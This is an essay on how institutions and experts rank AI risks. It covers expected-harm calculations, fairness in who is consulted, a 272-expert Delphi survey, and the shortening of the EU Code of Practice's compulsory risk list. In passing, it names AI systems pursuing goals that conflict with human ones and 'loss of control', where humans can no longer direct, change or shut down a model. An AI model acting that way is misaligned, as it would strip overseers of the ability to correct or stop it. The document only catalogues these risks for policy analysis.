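# Whose safety and whose future count when institutions rank AI risks

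## How a ranking of risks favours some people over others

Risk governance is the rules, bodies and procedures a society uses to identify, rank and act on risks. For artificial intelligence (AI), those bodies include legislatures, regulators, expert panels and AI companies, which make many of the decisions themselves. They have to compare very different risks. One automated system may wrongly refuse a family its housing benefit, while a more capable one might help a small group build a biological weapon. No institution has the staff or money to work equally hard on every risk, so each puts some ahead of others, and the people who face the highest-ranked risks get protection sooner.

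The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss non-profit, published a general risk framework in 2005, before the present concern about AI. A team under the risk researcher Ortwin Renn developed it. In the revised introduction to that framework, IRGC (2017) defines risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, consequences for "something that humans value". So someone has to say what is of value before anyone can measure a risk to it. This happens in the framework's first stage, pre-assessment, when an institution decides who the stakeholders are and how far its evaluation will reach in scope, scale and time. Those decisions shape much of the ranking before analysts produce any numbers.

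Institutions have a practical reason to rank risks. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that no organisation can prevent every failure and that trying to do so wastes scarce resources. An institution that declines to rank still favours some people over others. If an agency takes complaints in order of arrival, it favours people who know how to complain. If it splits its hours evenly across ten risks, a danger to dozens of people gets as much work as a danger to thousands. In the European Union, a risk's rank also has legal force. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for higher risks, so spam filters and customer service chatbots face few duties or none.

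People arguing about AI often distinguish present harm from long-horizon risk. Present harm is damage that AI systems already do to identifiable people, such as the wrongful refusal of a benefit. A long-horizon risk is a possible harm whose worst effects people expect years or generations ahead, or from systems more capable than today's. This distinction mixes when a harm happens with how large it is, but present harm can also be very large, since millions of small losses can add up.

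In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) document how often researchers define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems. This definition pushes work on bias, privacy and economic harm to the edge of the field. They argue that it also matters outside universities, because it affects which researchers count as experts and take part in political discussions. They would drop the definition and let every project that aims to reduce harm from AI compete on its merits. Their proposal doesn't include a way to compare those merits, so an institution would still need some common measure.

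### Expected harm

The usual measure is expected harm:

expected harm = probability of the event × severity if it happens

A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill 5,000 people comes to five expected deaths, the same as an accident that is certain to kill five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this expectation value as one of several meanings of "risk", and according to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* it is the standard one in professional risk analysis. The EU's AI Act has a similar definition, published online by the European Commission as *Article 3*, which combines the probability of harm with its severity but does not specify multiplying them.

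The formula is useful because it puts different kinds of danger on one scale and ignores how vivid they are. Vividness often misleads people. Many worry more about plane crashes than car accidents, although car accidents are far more likely. *Risk Ethics* notes that some people think ignoring such fears protects against costly over-caution, while supporters of precaution may see it as a defect.

The same work calls this kind of reasoning "strictly impersonal" because people enter the sum only as carriers of gains and losses, and a loss has the same value whoever bears it. So the result does not record who suffers the harm or who gains from the activity that causes it. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018), proposes a method that starts with those facts. It first sorts the people concerned into those who face the risk, those who benefit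 and those who decide (one person can be all three), and then looks for ethically troubling combinations of roles. An obvious candidate would be a company that decides to release a system and profits from it, while the system's errors harm other people.

The formula also leaves out whether people could have refused the risk. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts individual risks such as a fatty diet, which people more or less choose, with societal risks such as a liquefied-gas plant, which others tend to impose on them. Software that screens benefit claims is a societal risk in this sense.

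### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a ministry can fund work on only one of two risks over the next five years. Risk A is a faulty benefits system that, unless the ministry acts, is certain to cost 200,000 poor households $3,000 each a year, or $3 billion in total over the five years. Risk B is a disaster, made possible by AI, that would kill one million people and has probability p of happening in the same period.

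To compare lost income with deaths, the ministry needs to put a dollar value on a life. At 10 million dollars a life, one million deaths count as 10 trillion dollars, so the expected harm of Risk B is p × 10 trillion dollars. That exceeds the 3 billion dollars of Risk A when p is above 0.03% (3 billion ÷ 10 trillion).

Now suppose that the ministry gives extra weight to losses among the poor. The faulty system costs a household with an income of 15,000 dollars a fifth of that income, whereas the same loss would be a fiftieth of a 150,000-dollar income. If each dollar lost by a poor household counts five times, Risk A grows to 15 billion dollars, and Risk B ranks higher only if p exceeds 0.15%. If the ministry's mandate instead covers only single large incidents, Risk A disappears from the list, because its largest single incident is one household's loss.

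| Counting rule | Size of Risk A over five years | Risk B ranks higher when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts the same | 3 billion dollars | 0.03% (about 1 in 3,300) |
| Losses to the poor count five times | 15 billion dollars | 0.15% (about 1 in 670) |
| Only single large incidents count | nothing | zero |

The two dangers are the same under all three rules, but the ranking changes with a few choices the institution makes. Disputes over real rankings tend to be about these choices.

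The ranking depends on what counts as harm. The 3 billion dollar figure for Risk A covers only lost benefits. If debt and illness also cut short 200 lives in those households, valued at the same 10 million dollars each, Risk A would rise to 5 billion dollars and the cut-off for p to 0.05%. But the money the households lose stays in the state's budget, so a total for the whole country would offset the 3 billion dollar loss with a 3 billion dollar saving, and Risk A would nearly vanish. That result looks absurd, and it follows directly from ignoring who loses and who gains.

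Other harms cannot be given a price. If the state unlawfully refuses a family money, it has wronged them even if it pays later. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept* finds this tension in the AI Act, where the definition of risk suggests numbers but the protection of fundamental rights calls for a qualitative judgement. The Act's definition of a "serious incident", in the same European Commission text, lists a person's death alongside a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, but gives no way to compare their severity. Anyone who ranks the two has to look elsewhere for a severity scale, a table of which losses count as equally bad.

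A threshold is the size of harm, or the level of model capability, at which a duty begins. Some American state laws on AI define it per incident, so scattered losses never reach it. If Risk A struck ten million households at the same rate, they would lose 150 billion dollars in five years and the single-incident rule would still not apply. The reasons for having a separate rule for disasters are that a sudden disaster can overwhelm hospitals, nobody can compensate the dead, and a law that applied to every small error would be very hard to enforce. These reasons do not show that scattered losses matter less.

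Looking further ahead can change the order of the two risks if one of them is growing. If both run at a steady yearly rate, planning for ten years instead of five roughly doubles each of them and their order stays the same. But suppose that nearly all the probability of Risk B falls in years four and five, because the disaster requires models that do not exist yet. A ministry that plans two years ahead would then count 1.2 billion dollars of harm from Risk A and almost none from Risk B. A discount rate, the yearly percentage by which such calculations reduce later harms, also lowers Risk B relative to Risk A.

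The ranking also depends on p, the probability of Risk B. An expert who puts p at 0.01% implies an expected harm of 1 billion dollars, while one who puts it at 1% implies 100 billion. If every dollar counts equally, the two estimates give the ministry opposite rankings. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, technological risk analysis normally treats probability as an objective frequency or propensity, not just a degree of belief. This works for wrongful refusals, which an auditor can count in payment files, but not for a disaster that has never happened. In that case p is a judgement, and it depends largely on the choice of experts. Dropping Risk B for lack of data does not avoid that judgement, because it amounts to setting p at zero. For dangers that are both very serious and highly uncertain, IRGC advises precaution, which mainly means avoiding irreversible steps. A ministry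 that followed this advice might put Risk B first even if p were below the cut-off.

The figures for Risk A are also less reliable than they look. NIST warns that institutions often develop their own measures of harm, and that these may reflect factors unrelated to the actual impact. In the example, the agency that made the errors also keeps the files, which may omit families who gave up without appealing.

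### Fair shares and fair procedures

The choices behind a ranking raise two separate questions of fairness. Distributive fairness concerns how harms and benefits are divided among people. Procedural fairness concerns who could take part in the decision, what they knew, and whether they could contest it.

A decision can pass one test and fail the other. If a minister chose Risk A and repaired the benefits system without consulting anyone outside the ministry, the poorest households would gain from a decision in which they had no say. If the minister held a referendum instead, the 200,000 households might have 400,000 votes in a country of 40 million voters, or 1%, and everyone else could reasonably prefer protection from a disaster that might kill them too. Every voter would have a say, but the same households would go on losing money. IRGC lists these two failures separately in its catalogue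 of things that go wrong. "Inequity" means that a decision distributes risks and benefits unfairly, and "exclusion" means that it leaves out some stakeholders or their views.

*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* tries to combine the tests. It starts from the premise that everyone has a moral right not to face a risk that others create, unless something outweighs that right. An equitable system of risk-taking can outweigh it, but only if the system works to the advantage of the particular person at risk. A gain for society as a whole is not enough. By this standard, the ministry could not defend its faulty software by pointing to lower administrative costs, though it might have a defence if the software also paid these households faster and the errors did not always affect them. The standard gives each person a claim that larger benefits to others cannot override, but it offers little help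 when two groups have such claims and the budget covers only one, which is the situation that makes ranking necessary.

### How much say people can have

Procedures differ in how much influence they give people over a decision. An institution can inform people of what it has decided. It can consult them, which means asking for their views but making the decision itself. It can share the decision, so that nothing happens until both sides agree on terms. It can also give people a veto, which lets them stop a plan.

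*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) offers a finer scale, with eight rungs. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, an American federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, do not count as participation. She calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because officials keep the right to decide. Citizens gain power over the result only on the top three rungs. In a partnership they can negotiate, and with delegated power or citizen control they hold most of the seats or run the programme.

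Arnstein's examples show why being consulted may change little. Survey after survey reported that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most of the mothers had answered without knowing their other options, and Arnstein suspected that playgrounds would have ranked lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. An institution that asks the public to rank AI risks from a list it drew up alone has the same problem. Consultation did change a plan in Denver, where planners assumed that residents whom local shopkeepers overcharged needed consumer education. The residents replied that those shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. The planners chose to listen, but consultation did not oblige them to, as a veto held by the residents would have. In Model Cities, Congress gave the final veto to city councils,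 and Arnstein estimated that the vast majority of the programmes stayed at placation or lower.

IRGC's "escalator" involves more groups in a decision depending on what is known about the risk. Regulators and industry experts are enough for a simple risk. Outside scientists join when the risk is complex, affected people when it is uncertain, and civil society when people disagree about the values at stake. IRGC wants participation to improve decisions, whereas Arnstein wanted it to shift power to people who had none. IRGC also warns that a process with too many participants can end in inertia, a problem that Arnstein's ladder does not cover. The escalator's main weakness is that whoever classifies a risk also decides who takes part. A ministry that classifies its benefit errors as "simple" can exclude the affected households and still follow the scheme.

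The households in Risk A can be identified, so they could in principle elect people to speak for them. Nobody knows who would be among the million dead in Risk B, so either everyone takes part or someone speaks on the victims' behalf. No procedure fully removes this difference between present harms and long-horizon risks. But even people who can be identified may not be heard. The people an AI system harms are not always its users, as NIST points out, and an institution that consults only users will miss those who aren't.

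At an American workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Gloria Washington of Howard University observed that developers often involve communities only after something has hurt them. Tawanna Dillahunt of the University of Michigan described a different approach, in which researchers share decisions with a community from the start instead of asking for its input after making the main ones. Tom Kochan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cited the strikes by American screen actors and writers, which won new limits on the use of AI. The strikers could apply pressure by withholding their work, but a household that lives on benefits has no comparable way to do so, since leaving the system means giving up the money.

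## How 272 experts ranked 24 AI risks

Institutions depend on expert judgement for risks without a track record. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected such judgements from 272 people who work on AI risk. They asked about 24 risks at once, so readers can compare biased hiring software with AI-designed weapons. The core team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work. MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, presents the ranking to business leaders as a way to sort through AI risks, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives a general audience a seven-minute overview.

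### Three anonymous rounds

The team used the Delphi method, in which researchers survey a panel several times and let its members revise their answers after seeing the others' responses. The answers are anonymous so that nobody defers to the most senior person. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them if they wished. In October and again in November, they saw how the whole panel had answered, read the comments and could revise their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

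To find the experts, the team wrote to conference attendees and authors, asked them to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and put a self-nomination form online. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people by direct email or through colleagues, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The team could not track response rates for the professional networks or the online form.

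The list of risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository. A group led by Peter Slattery, who also co-wrote the Delphi study, had collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and found that most fitted into 24 categories. The categories fall into seven domains: discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human–computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves.

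Some of the categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to do harm, while "Dangerous capabilities" covers systems whose abilities could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or goals of their own. Using AI to help make a biological weapon would fit both, so one feared disaster can take up two places near the top of the list.

The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm. They rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately kept the second description short and accepts that different experts may have imagined different policies. One panellist objected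 to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nobody cuts costs on safety in nuclear power.

### Five levels of harm

The severity scale has five levels and describes each of them for ten areas of harm. Three of those areas show how it works.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under 10,000 dollars | Slight irregularities at most |
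| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | 10,000 to 1 million dollars | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | 1 million to 100 million dollars | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | 100 million to 10 billion dollars | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | 100 billion dollars or more | Global collapse of democracy |

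For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of harm, according to how likely each level seemed by September 2030. An expert who thought a risk would probably cause dozens of deaths, but might cause millions, could put 80 points on level 3 and 20 on level 5. The points on level 5 are that expert's probability of catastrophe. The severity score is the average of the level numbers, weighted by the points, which is 3.4 in this example.

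These are the five risks with the highest average scores under business as usual:

| Risk | Severity score | Probability of catastrophe (95% interval) | The same with pragmatic mitigations | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 84 |
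| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | 71 |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" means that AI concentrates wealth and control in a few hands.

The five scores are within 0.05 points of each other, so their order means little. The score also differs from expected harm. Each level adds one point to the score, but on the money scale the upper limit of each of the first four levels is a hundred times that of the level below. A risk scores 3 if an expert is certain it will kill a few dozen people, but also if the expert sees a 50% chance of no harm and a 50% chance of more than a million deaths, an expected toll of over 500,000.

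This way of averaging affects which risks make the top five. False information is there because the experts thought moderately bad outcomes very likely. They thought catastrophe was more likely to come from AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones (about 17%) or from a failure of governance (about 14%), so both would rank above false information if the ranking used only the probability of catastrophe.

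### Eighteen risks above 10%

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way. They didn't ask the experts for a combined probability, and the outcomes are probably correlated, since one attack or political crisis could count toward several risks. They also describe 10% as a reference level with no special meaning, and small changes to the scale could move risks across it.

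With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. The mitigations lowered the figures for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics the most, by about ten points each. They seemed to help less with harms that come from how economies work. One panellist called power centralisation stubborn because the companies that build AI are also the best placed to profit from it.

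Environmental harm had 34 raters, the fewest of any category, so a ministry that took these five risks as its agenda would be relying on a small group for one of them. If two of the 34 answered 50% instead of 5%, the average would rise by 2.6 points, more than the margin that keeps environmental harm among the five.

The team also did not ask which safeguards work or what they cost, so a lower-ranked risk that is cheap to fix might still deserve money first.

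### A million deaths or 100 billion dollars

In the summary of the results, examples of a catastrophe include more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. If these two thresholds are equally bad, a death is valued at 100,000 dollars. The ministry in the earlier worked example valued a life at 10 million dollars, a hundred times as much. At that value, a loss of 100 billion dollars would match 10,000 deaths, which the scale rates one level lower, as "severe".

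The team raised the money threshold from 10 billion to 100 billion dollars after pilot testers pointed out that some risks already cause more than 10 billion dollars of damage a year. The change left a gap, and one panellist asked which level to choose for a loss between the two figures.

In their comments, some experts explained that they rated a risk as catastrophic because of financial losses alone. One wrote that AI-assisted financial scams already exceed a catastrophic threshold of 20 billion dollars a year, or 100 billion over the five years. Another calculated that a million software engineers earning 100,000 dollars each would lose 100 billion dollars in one year without work, and added that this could happen in a future that was going well. The published percentages do not separate answers like these from fears of mass death, so a reader who takes "21% chance of catastrophe" to mean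 a million deaths may be imagining something that many of the raters did not have in mind.

Adding up losses this way helps people whose individual losses are small and scattered, since fraud against millions of households can reach the top level. But every dollar counts the same, so a year without work for a million people who earn 100,000 dollars a year counts as a catastrophe, while 50 million workers who earn 2,000 dollars a year would have to lose their jobs for a year to reach the same level.

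Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms described at the same level may not be equally bad. For example, they say authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can remove, shares the top level with a million deaths but may be closer in severity to 100 million. They think fixing this would take a separate Delphi study on the scale alone.

### Harms the scale had no place for

None of the ten areas of harm directly covers animals or AI systems. Animals are included only as part of environmental damage, for instance when a species dies out. AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could suffer, was one of the 24 risks, but the team told experts to rate it by adapting the column for human and civil rights, which many found difficult. One expert rated the risk as almost certainly nothing, but added that if AI systems could suffer, their suffering might far exceed that of all factory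 farming. The team left AI welfare out of its main charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings to mean that it is unimportant.

The severity scale can also miss harms to people. At the end of the survey, all the experts saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that worried them most. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, came 8th on this list but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may get attention because they are vivid, or that the experts may care about harms the scale does not fully capture. The second explanation seems likely to account for at least part of the gap, because none of the scale's ten areas covers mental health, relationships or the ability to think for oneself. One panellist described overreliance as a silent loss of judgement that is very hard to reverse, and the scale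 has no column for this.

The experts agreed little on this question. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in only 26.8% of answers, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%.

The five-year horizon also gives less weight to slow harms. The team chose it because they thought three years would tie experts too closely to current systems, while ten or fifteen would add much more uncertainty than useful information. That is a reasonable compromise for people planning a budget, but it leaves out harms that arrive later. One expert on AI welfare expected catastrophically bad decisions in the 2030s and considered them less likely before 2030, so most of that worry fell outside the survey.

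### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. They judged AI users and "affected stakeholders" the most vulnerable, with typical ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks. Affected stakeholders are people who bear the effects of AI decisions without necessarily using the system, such as employees whose managers rely on it. Companies that supply computing power and data had a typical rating of 2 for vulnerability. Developers were rated between these groups, mainly because they face lawsuits and damage to their reputation.

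The order for responsibility was almost the reverse. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, got 4 or 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Affected people got 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues note that the same split exists in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients bear the danger and manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it. Binding standards and liability put pressure on whoever is responsible in those industries, but such mechanisms are new or missing for AI.

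Some experts on the panel disagreed with this division. One compared AI to a knife and argued that holding manufacturers responsible for stabbings would leave the world with blunt knives. Another argued that regulators are no more responsible for AI fraud than a judge is for crime. Part of the disagreement comes from the question, which combined who ought to act, who is able to act and whose conduct causes the harm. A regulator may meet the first two criteria and a developer all three, but each receives only one number.

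The groups are also very broad. A family that loses its housing benefit and a shareholder whose investment falls could both count as affected stakeholders. The survey recorded vulnerability by role and industry but not by income, age or country, so the results show that the public is exposed but not which part of it. One panellist wrote that the global south is especially vulnerable to power centralisation, but the form had no column for rating that.

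The industry categories cause a similar problem. The team adapted 14 sectors from a North American business classification, and the experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable. Hotels and restaurants came near the bottom, in a category that also includes civil society organisations. One expert objected that a 2022 cyberattack on the Red Cross had exposed the personal data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people, including some separated from their families by war. An agency that used these ratings to decide which sectors to help first would reach banks long before aid organisations.

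### Whether another panel would have chosen differently

The team recorded a region for 211 of the experts, and 167 of them (79%) came from North America or Europe. Seventeen came from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Men made up 68% of the panel. Participants needed professional or academic experience with AI risk, so someone whose only experience of it was being wrongly refused a benefit could not take part.

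It is hard to say how much this affected the ranking, because the published results do not compare answers by region or gender. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) offers indirect evidence that location matters. It used a language model to sort news reports from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa into the domains of the MIT taxonomy. Socioeconomic and environmental risks got the most coverage overall, but a much smaller share in India and Israel than in the other four countries. Within the United States, right-leaning outlets gave most prominence to malicious use and left-leaning ones to socioeconomic and environmental risks. The sample contains only free English-language articles, and news coverage does not directly measure what people fear. Still, if news priorities vary this much between countries,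 a panel with two African members is weak evidence of what a worldwide panel would say.

The experts' alarm about AI may skew the results more than their geography does. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. In earlier forecasting research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, did. The team reports that its figures agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but they could still be several times too high.

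If every expert exaggerated by the same factor, correcting for it would leave fewer than 18 risks above 10% but wouldn't change their order. But the experts did not all rate the same risks. If people who study weapons are more pessimistic by temperament than people who study privacy, weapons will rank higher for that reason alone.

A smaller European survey provides a partial check. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a two-round survey of 29 policymakers, academics, campaigners and industry staff in mid-2024. They used a Policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method designed to bring out disagreements rather than settle them, and let new people join in the second round. When asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% of the first-round panel were especially concerned about concentration of power, 46% about disinformation and 41% about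 algorithmic discrimination. Several said they worried more about near- and medium-term harms than about human extinction.

Concentration of power is prominent in both studies, which suggests that its prominence does not depend on one team's choice of experts or wording. Discrimination ranks third in the European study but is outside the top five in the larger one, both by severity and as a concern. Only 22 people answered the European question, and it was about democracy, which makes discrimination more relevant and bioweapons less so. The difference could therefore come from the question as easily as from the panel.

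It makes sense to ask experts how likely a harm is, because most people lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. Experts can also check some of their estimates, such as those for cybercrime, against past records. Expertise helps much less with choosing the scale. Knowing how a language model works does not help anyone decide how many dollars equal a death, or whether loneliness belongs in the table. A small research team settled those points, with advice from six pilot testers, before the 272 experts rated anything. More panellists from Africa or Asia would have made the probabilities more representative, but would not have changed the table.

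Neither study surveyed the public, so they cannot show where ordinary people would have disagreed. Ojanen and colleagues did ask their experts about citizen participation. Most considered new forms of it, such as citizen panels, highly desirable but much less likely to happen, and 45% named the lack of them as one of the most important gaps in the European Union's approach. But when ranking priorities for AI governance, the experts put transparent and fair systems first and citizen participation last. One explained that governments first need to define which decisions participation could inform.

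## How Europe chose the risks that AI developers must assess

On 10 July 2025, two months before the expert survey opened, the European Union published a much shorter list of AI risks. Unlike the expert ranking, which has no legal force, this list affects what companies have to do. It is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers models that can do many kinds of tasks and that other firms build into their products.

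Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act only gives examples of these risks, and the Code specifies them in more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The drafters assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Many other firms build on these companies' models, so the choice of risks also matters to many people outside them.

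### The definition of systemic risk

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, reprint the Act's definition. A risk is systemic if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
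- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

Fundamental rights are the rights in the EU's Charter, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The definition of systemic risk mentions them, but whether a biased model poses such a risk depends mostly on the words "specific to" in that definition.

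Comparing a model with the most advanced ones also produces odd results as other models catch up. Suppose only today's best models can write convincing fake news reports in every EU language, and in two years a free model can too. The reports would then do at least as much damage as before, but the risk would no longer be specific to the most advanced models.

The Act has a separate test for which models fall under the systemic-risk duties. It presumes they apply to a model if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria that include how many businesses and people use it. Wide reach can therefore bring a model under the rules, and much of the argument over the Code was about whether it can also make a risk systemic.

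### Thirteen drafters and nearly a thousand participants

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs. It chose them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and for a balance of gender and geography. Nine of them wrote the chapter on safety and security, which contains the list of risks. The nine included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The other four handled transparency and copyright.

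Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and other groups joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. They met in working groups and could comment there or in writing. An initial consultation had received 427 submissions. Surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336 more, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

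Participants had little time to respond to the drafts, with 19 December to 15 January for the second and 19 days in March for the third. In their opening statement to the second draft, the chairs admitted that they had not had time to deal with everything and warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not reached them yet. In Arnstein's terms this was consultation, since participants gave their views and the 13 experts decided what to write. The Commission and the member states' representatives then assessed the result.

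According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, the AI Office also invited companies that develop general-purpose models, as the "main addressees" of the Code, to separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, before the drafters had published anything, and a fourth round followed in late March 2025. The official timeline lists no matching series for people affected by AI decisions, although civil society participants attended a workshop of their own on 24 March.

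Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected in 2025 that the workshops gave large technology companies privileged access to the drafters. The Commission justifies the workshops on the grounds that these companies have to apply the Code, and it promised transparency about the discussions. Companies know things that drafters need, such as how long a test takes and what it can detect. That is a good reason to ask them whether a measure is feasible, but a weaker reason to give them extra time to argue about which harms deserve attention, and a private workshop can easily cover both. Still, the workshops alone do not prove that the companies had more influence than others, or show why any particular risk was dropped from the list.

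### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The list changed with each draft.

| Version | Main list of risks | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of human oversight; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | On the main list |
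| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | On an optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example to draw on when looking for other risks |

The law firm DLA Piper summarised the six risks in the first draft. The second draft merged automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of further models, into loss of human oversight. It kept discrimination and described it in terms that would cover many ordinary people, such as the widespread use of models in "high-stakes automated decision systems", but it excluded deliberate misuse.

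Privacy never had its own entry on the compulsory list. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* places it among the "additional risks for consideration", together with child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Discrimination was the only fundamental rights risk with its own entry on the compulsory list, though manipulation also threatens rights, so critics were imprecise when they sometimes described the later change as the removal of fundamental rights from that list. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in its comments on the first draft that the list neglected "evidenced current risks" to rights in favour of theoretical safety risks (CDT, 2024). Evidence of dangerous behaviour by advanced models has grown since then, so the word "theoretical" is less accurate now, but the complaint that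 the list neglected current risks to rights does not depend on that word.

In the second draft, the drafters explained how they had chosen the risks. They looked for harms that happen fast, set off other harms, cannot be undone, or take only a few people to cause. These features fit a cyberattack on a power grid better than biased hiring software, which turns people down one at a time over many years. The drafters also asked whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether the company that made the model could assess it, and whether anyone had shown how to do so.

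The question about international frameworks favors including discrimination. One framework the drafters cited was a code of conduct from the Hiroshima Process of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) points out that this code explicitly covers harmful bias, discrimination and privacy. Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a parliamentary staffer, and the other two took part in drafting the European Code.

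The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration" and weakened the commitments that applied to that list. Under the second draft, signatories promised to consider the additional risks and to set tiers, which are levels of danger defined in advance, for every risk they identified. Each risk needed a tier that the company would find unacceptable. The third draft required tiers only for the four main risks, so a company could select a privacy risk for assessment without defining an unacceptable level of it.

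The drafters gave several reasons. They read the Act as covering only risks that result from the most advanced capabilities, and they thought other laws handled the rest better. They also wanted to make compliance easy by building on the safety frameworks that many AI companies already had. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one person at the March workshop spoke of reducing requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation.

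Building on company frameworks is practical because the Code's signatories can start with tests they know how to run, but it also lets companies' earlier choices shape the public list. *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a letter from the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others, argues that only one of the company frameworks the drafters had cited seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse content. The letter's signatories also feared that the chairs were under heavy pressure to shorten the Code so that more companies would sign. Such pressure arises because the Code is voluntary and model developers can always threaten not to sign.

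### What the final text requires

Under the final Code, every signatory must assess four "specified systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** a model helps people to carry out attacks with such weapons or materials, or contributes to accidents.
- **Loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
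- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

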